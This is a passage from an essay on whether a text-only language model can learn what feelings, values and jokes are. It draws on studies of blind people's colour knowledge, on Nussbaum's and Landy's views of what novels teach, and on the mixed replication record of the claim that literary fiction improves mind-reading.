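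Some philosophers hold that any state with all the causes and effects of fear is fear. Those effects include a pounding heart and running away, which text can only describe. This view therefore supports the idea that a model can know what causes fear and what fear leads people to do, but whether it can know the feeling itself remains in dispute. More broadly, *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that treating meanings as structures in people's minds weakens the requirement that words be connected to the world, but doesn't by itself explain what gives a model's words their meaning.

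Another reply is that language models may inherit what words refer to, much as people can talk about the mathematician Peano without having met him because their community has passed down his name. Mandelkern and Linzen make this argument, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). If they are right, "grief" in a model's output refers to grief, just as it does when a child who has never lost anybody uses the word. But the child doesn't yet know what grief is like, so the argument doesn't show whether text can teach what a feeling is like. The survey also reports a 2022 poll in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

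### What blind people know about colour

People blind from birth provide evidence of how much language can teach about an experience someone has never had. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many of them know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* reports that blind and sighted adults also judge the similarity of words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse" almost identically.

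Some of this knowledge is subtle. Sighted people tend to think of red as heavier than yellow. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from early in life thought so too, though less strongly. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* reports that colour-blind people connect colours with emotions much as others do, probably through language and general knowledge. But they do see some colours, so this is a weaker test.

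Blind people share much of sighted people's knowledge but differ in the finer details, especially about animals, according to *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* notes that blind and sighted people agree more about the colours of bananas and stop signs than about those of objects whose colour has no function. One likely reason is that blind people learn about colour through language, and people have more reason to mention the colour of a stop sign, which drivers need to know, than the colour of a stapler.

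By analogy, a model could know a lot about embarrassment without ever having been embarrassed, but make mistakes about details that people rarely write down. However, a blind person learns about colour with the help of hearing, touch, a body and other people. Someone who has heard a trumpet, for example, can partly understand a friend who calls a scarlet coat loud. A model trained only on text has no senses to draw on. The studies show that language can partly make up for one missing sense, but not that it can make up for all of them at once.

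Lacking a body matters most for understanding feelings. In 1884 the psychologist William James proposed that an emotion is the awareness of changes in one's body, so people feel afraid because they tremble. If he was right, a system without a body lacks what every emotion has in common, whereas a blind person lacks only one kind of experience.

### Nussbaum and Landy on what novels teach

Sceptics often contrast a model with a human reader, who draws on life experience to understand a book. The strength of this contrast depends on how well we understand what human readers get from novels, and philosophers disagree about that.

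Martha Nussbaum argued in *Love's Knowledge* (1990) that novels give moral knowledge that a philosophical treatise can't. In one of her examples, from Henry James's *The Golden Bowl*, Maggie Verver talks with her father Adam, to whom she is unusually close, before he moves to America with his wife. As they talk, Adam pictures his daughter as a creature floating and shining in a warm sea. A treatise could say that a father should respect his grown daughter's independence, but many fathers would agree and still treat their daughters as children. Nussbaum thinks Adam's moral achievement lies in seeing Maggie with this mixture of love and wonder, and that a reader learns from sharing his view of her.

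The claim extends Brooks's objection to paraphrase from poetry to ethics. A language model processes all of Henry James's sentences rather than a summary, which helps if the knowledge is in them. But Nussbaum also thinks that the reader's emotional response is part of the knowledge, so a model that could only describe that response accurately would miss some of what the novel teaches.

Joshua Landy, a literary scholar at Stanford, doubts that novels improve people's morals. At a 2014 debate there, he said that the best one can say of literature is that "its effects are not reliable" (Tackett, 2014, *Stanford scholars debate the moral merits of reading fiction*). He worries that fiction changes beliefs by stirring emotions instead of giving reasons, so it is as useful for spreading false beliefs as true ones. He would prefer to teach people to tell good arguments from bad. He also dislikes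 the idea that literature is useless unless it improves us, since it can console or enchant people. Paula Moya, on the same panel, defended fiction as a way of exploring what it means to be ethical in a particular time and place, citing the friendships in Toni Morrison's *Sula*.

Nussbaum could accept that the effects vary, because a book can contain knowledge that careless readers miss. Landy's objection is stronger against the view that reading good books leads to good conduct, whether the reader is a teenager or a language model.

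### Does literary fiction improve mind-reading?

In 2013, the psychologists David Kidd and Emanuele Castano tested the narrower claim that literary fiction makes people better at working out what others think and feel. They reasoned that literary characters are hard to read, so readers have to practise. Science in the Classroom's *A point to reading* reprints the paper with notes.

Some participants read a short literary text, such as a prize-winning story, while others read popular fiction, non-fiction or nothing. Most then took the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, which shows 36 photographs of people's eyes and offers four words for each, such as "irritated" and "playful". One of the five experiments used photographs of whole faces instead. In all five, people did better after reading literary fiction.

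Other researchers got mixed results when they tried to repeat the finding. *Does reading a single passage of literary fiction really improve theory of mind?* (Panero and colleagues, 2016), a collaboration between three research groups, found no significant advantage. *Does a single session of reading literary fiction prime enhanced mentalising performance?* (Samur, Tops and Koole, 2017) also found none, although it used many of the same texts. *The Effect of Reading a Short Passage of Literary Fiction* (van Kuijk, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2018) did find the effect.

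| Experiment | People | Better scores after literary fiction? |
|---|---|---|
| Kidd and Castano, experiment 1 | 86 | Yes, than after non-fiction |
| Experiment 2 | 114 | Yes, than after popular fiction or nothing |
| Experiment 3 | 69 | Yes, than after popular fiction |
| Experiment 4 | 72 | Yes, than after popular fiction |
| Experiment 5 | 356 | Yes, than after popular fiction or nothing |
| Panero and colleagues | 792 | No |
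| Samur and colleagues, four experiments | 1,006 in total | No |
| van Kuijk and colleagues | 393 | Yes, than after popular fiction |

The successful replication depends on the rules for excluding participants. The literary group averaged 27.7 out of 36 and the popular-fiction group 26.2 when van Kuijk and colleagues excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds per page *on average*, as Kidd and Castano did. In an earlier Dutch article about the same data, members of the team used different rules, mainly excluding anybody who spent less than 30 seconds on *any* page, and found no effect. They admit that the stricter rule may be the better one, since somebody who skips a page hasn't read the story. FORRT's record of replications, *Reading Literary Fiction Improves Theory of Mind*, lists four failures, one mixed result and one success. The success and one of the failures are these two analyses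 of the same people.

The 2013 study was also among the eight that failed to replicate when a larger project retested 21 social science findings from *Nature* and *Science*, according to the Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018). Kidd and Castano themselves ran three more experiments, reported in *Reading literary fiction and theory of mind* (2019), and got mixed results.

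Pooled experiments suggest that reading fiction slightly improves social cognition. *Fiction reading has a small positive impact on social cognition* combined 14 studies and estimated a benefit of about 0.15 standard deviations over reading non-fiction or nothing. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen fiction reader would outscore someone from the comparison group about 54 percent of the time. *Cognitive effects and correlates of reading fiction* (2024) combined 70 experiments on a wider range of abilities and estimated a benefit of 0.14, with significant gains only in empathy and understanding other minds. Chang (2026), in *Empathy and perspective-taking in literary fiction*, estimated 0.23 from 12 studies.

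To detect an effect this small in four experiments out of five, researchers would need roughly 700 people in each group (about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.15²). No experiment in the table had nearly that many, so the failures are good evidence against a large effect but can't rule out a small one. The original experiments were much smaller, so it is suspicious that all five succeeded. Van Kuijk and colleagues analysed four of them and found that the results were not good evidence, because they clustered too near the threshold for statistical significance.

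### A life and a library

These experiments measure what adults gain from one story, which is probably very little because, as van Kuijk and colleagues point out, adults practise understanding other people every day. A model has had no such practice, so we can't infer from these results how much it might learn from text. Similarly, a driving manual would teach an experienced driver almost nothing but could teach a great deal to somebody who had never seen a car, though they still couldn't drive after reading it.

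Years of reading would be a fairer comparison, and the review *Reading about minds* explains that theories of how stories help usually assume repeated exposure. People who have read more fiction score higher on the eyes test. But Panero and colleagues note that people who are good at understanding others may enjoy fiction more, and that verbal ability may also play a part. The test depends heavily on vocabulary, so readers may score higher because they know words such as "playful".

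Even if reading improves people's understanding of others, it may not make them kinder. Kidd told the Stanford audience that bullies are good at reading minds, which helps them work out what will hurt someone. Chang found that reading led people to share others' feelings and help them less consistently than it improved their understanding of others. If a model learns from novels to recognise suffering but doesn't become more considerate, it may resemble many human readers.

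Readers can use their own experience to correct what they took from a book. A young reader may think that a cheerful widow in a novel can't have loved her husband. Years later, after laughing at a funeral, the same reader may see the scene differently. A model trained only on text can be corrected only by more text, such as a memoir by a widow who laughed at a funeral. People have written down an enormous number of such corrections, but they have probably left out whatever seemed too obvious, too private or too hard to describe.

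### Values

Values are probably easier to learn from text than feelings or jokes. "Justice" doesn't refer to a physical object that a model would need to perceive, and people argue about it largely in words. Bender and Koller's argument still partly applies, because people write about their values selectively. A society's books may praise hospitality while its people avoid strangers, and a model trained only on those books would misrepresent them.

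Researchers could test this by asking a model how people in a town would react to a practice nobody has written about, then observing what the townspeople do as well as what they say. If the model's predictions were accurate and the townspeople recognised its reasons as their own, that would be good evidence that text had taught the model what they value. If it predicted what they said well but what they did badly, something important would be missing from the text.

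If the model acts on a value consistently, even when doing so has drawbacks, the wording changes or it is playing another character, that is evidence that the value also guides its behaviour.

### Emotion

Theories of emotion disagree about what a model would need to have an emotion. On William James's theory, it would need a body to be aware of. Nussbaum later argued, in *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), that emotions are judgements about things that matter to one's own life, and that no particular bodily feeling is part of their definition. On her view, a model wouldn't need a racing heart, but something would have to matter to it. Predicting text doesn't obviously give a model a body or make anything matter to it.

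Knowledge of emotion is easier to test. Following the research on blindness, researchers could compare how well a model knows what people often write about feelings and what they seldom write. Thousands of novels mention that a frightened heart races, but few describe how long a blush seems to last, or whether homesickness feels more like hunger or cold. Researchers could choose questions on which people agree, check how often the answers appear in print, and give a model both common and rare ones. If it did as well on the rare ones, text would convey more about feeling than sceptics expect. If it did much worse on them, that would be a sign of what experience adds.

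Neither result would show whether the model feels anything, since it may only be imitating human writing. Emotion vectors don't settle that question either. The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner have proposed a test that avoids imitation. They would keep an AI system away from what people say about consciousness, then see whether it developed ideas about consciousness by itself. Success would be hard to explain as copying, but failure would be weaker evidence, since an animal or a baby may feel pain without having any ideas about consciousness.

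### Humour

Much of what makes a written joke work is on the page. The joke about the whispering patient also requires knowledge about doctors and affairs, but text is full of it. A model can also learn from votes what a certain audience enjoys. So the premise that text lacks the necessary information looks weak for explaining jokes or predicting laughter, except where a joke depends on delivery or on a memory that two friends share.

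Intent is harder to establish, because an audience can see it where there is none. Islander A read sincerity into "Cool idea, great job!", and people can likewise read wit into text that is funny only by accident. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a longer version of the bear problem and found the results "highly entertaining", though GPT-2 presumably did not intend to amuse anyone. Laughter therefore shows how the listener interpreted the text, and is only indirect evidence about the model.

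Researchers could get better evidence by checking whether the model represents both the patient and the lover before it writes "Come right in", then suppressing its representation of the lover to see whether the ending changes. If it did, the model would be using the double meaning to build the joke. If the ending stayed the same, the model might only be repeating a joke from its training text.

A model could pass this test without being amused. A comedy writer has laughed at other people's jokes, and she may rely on those memories when she judges a new line. Researchers could test whether lacking such memories puts a model at a disadvantage by comparing its choices with hers in front of the same audience. If its jokes did as well as hers year after year, that would show that writing comedy doesn't require being amused.
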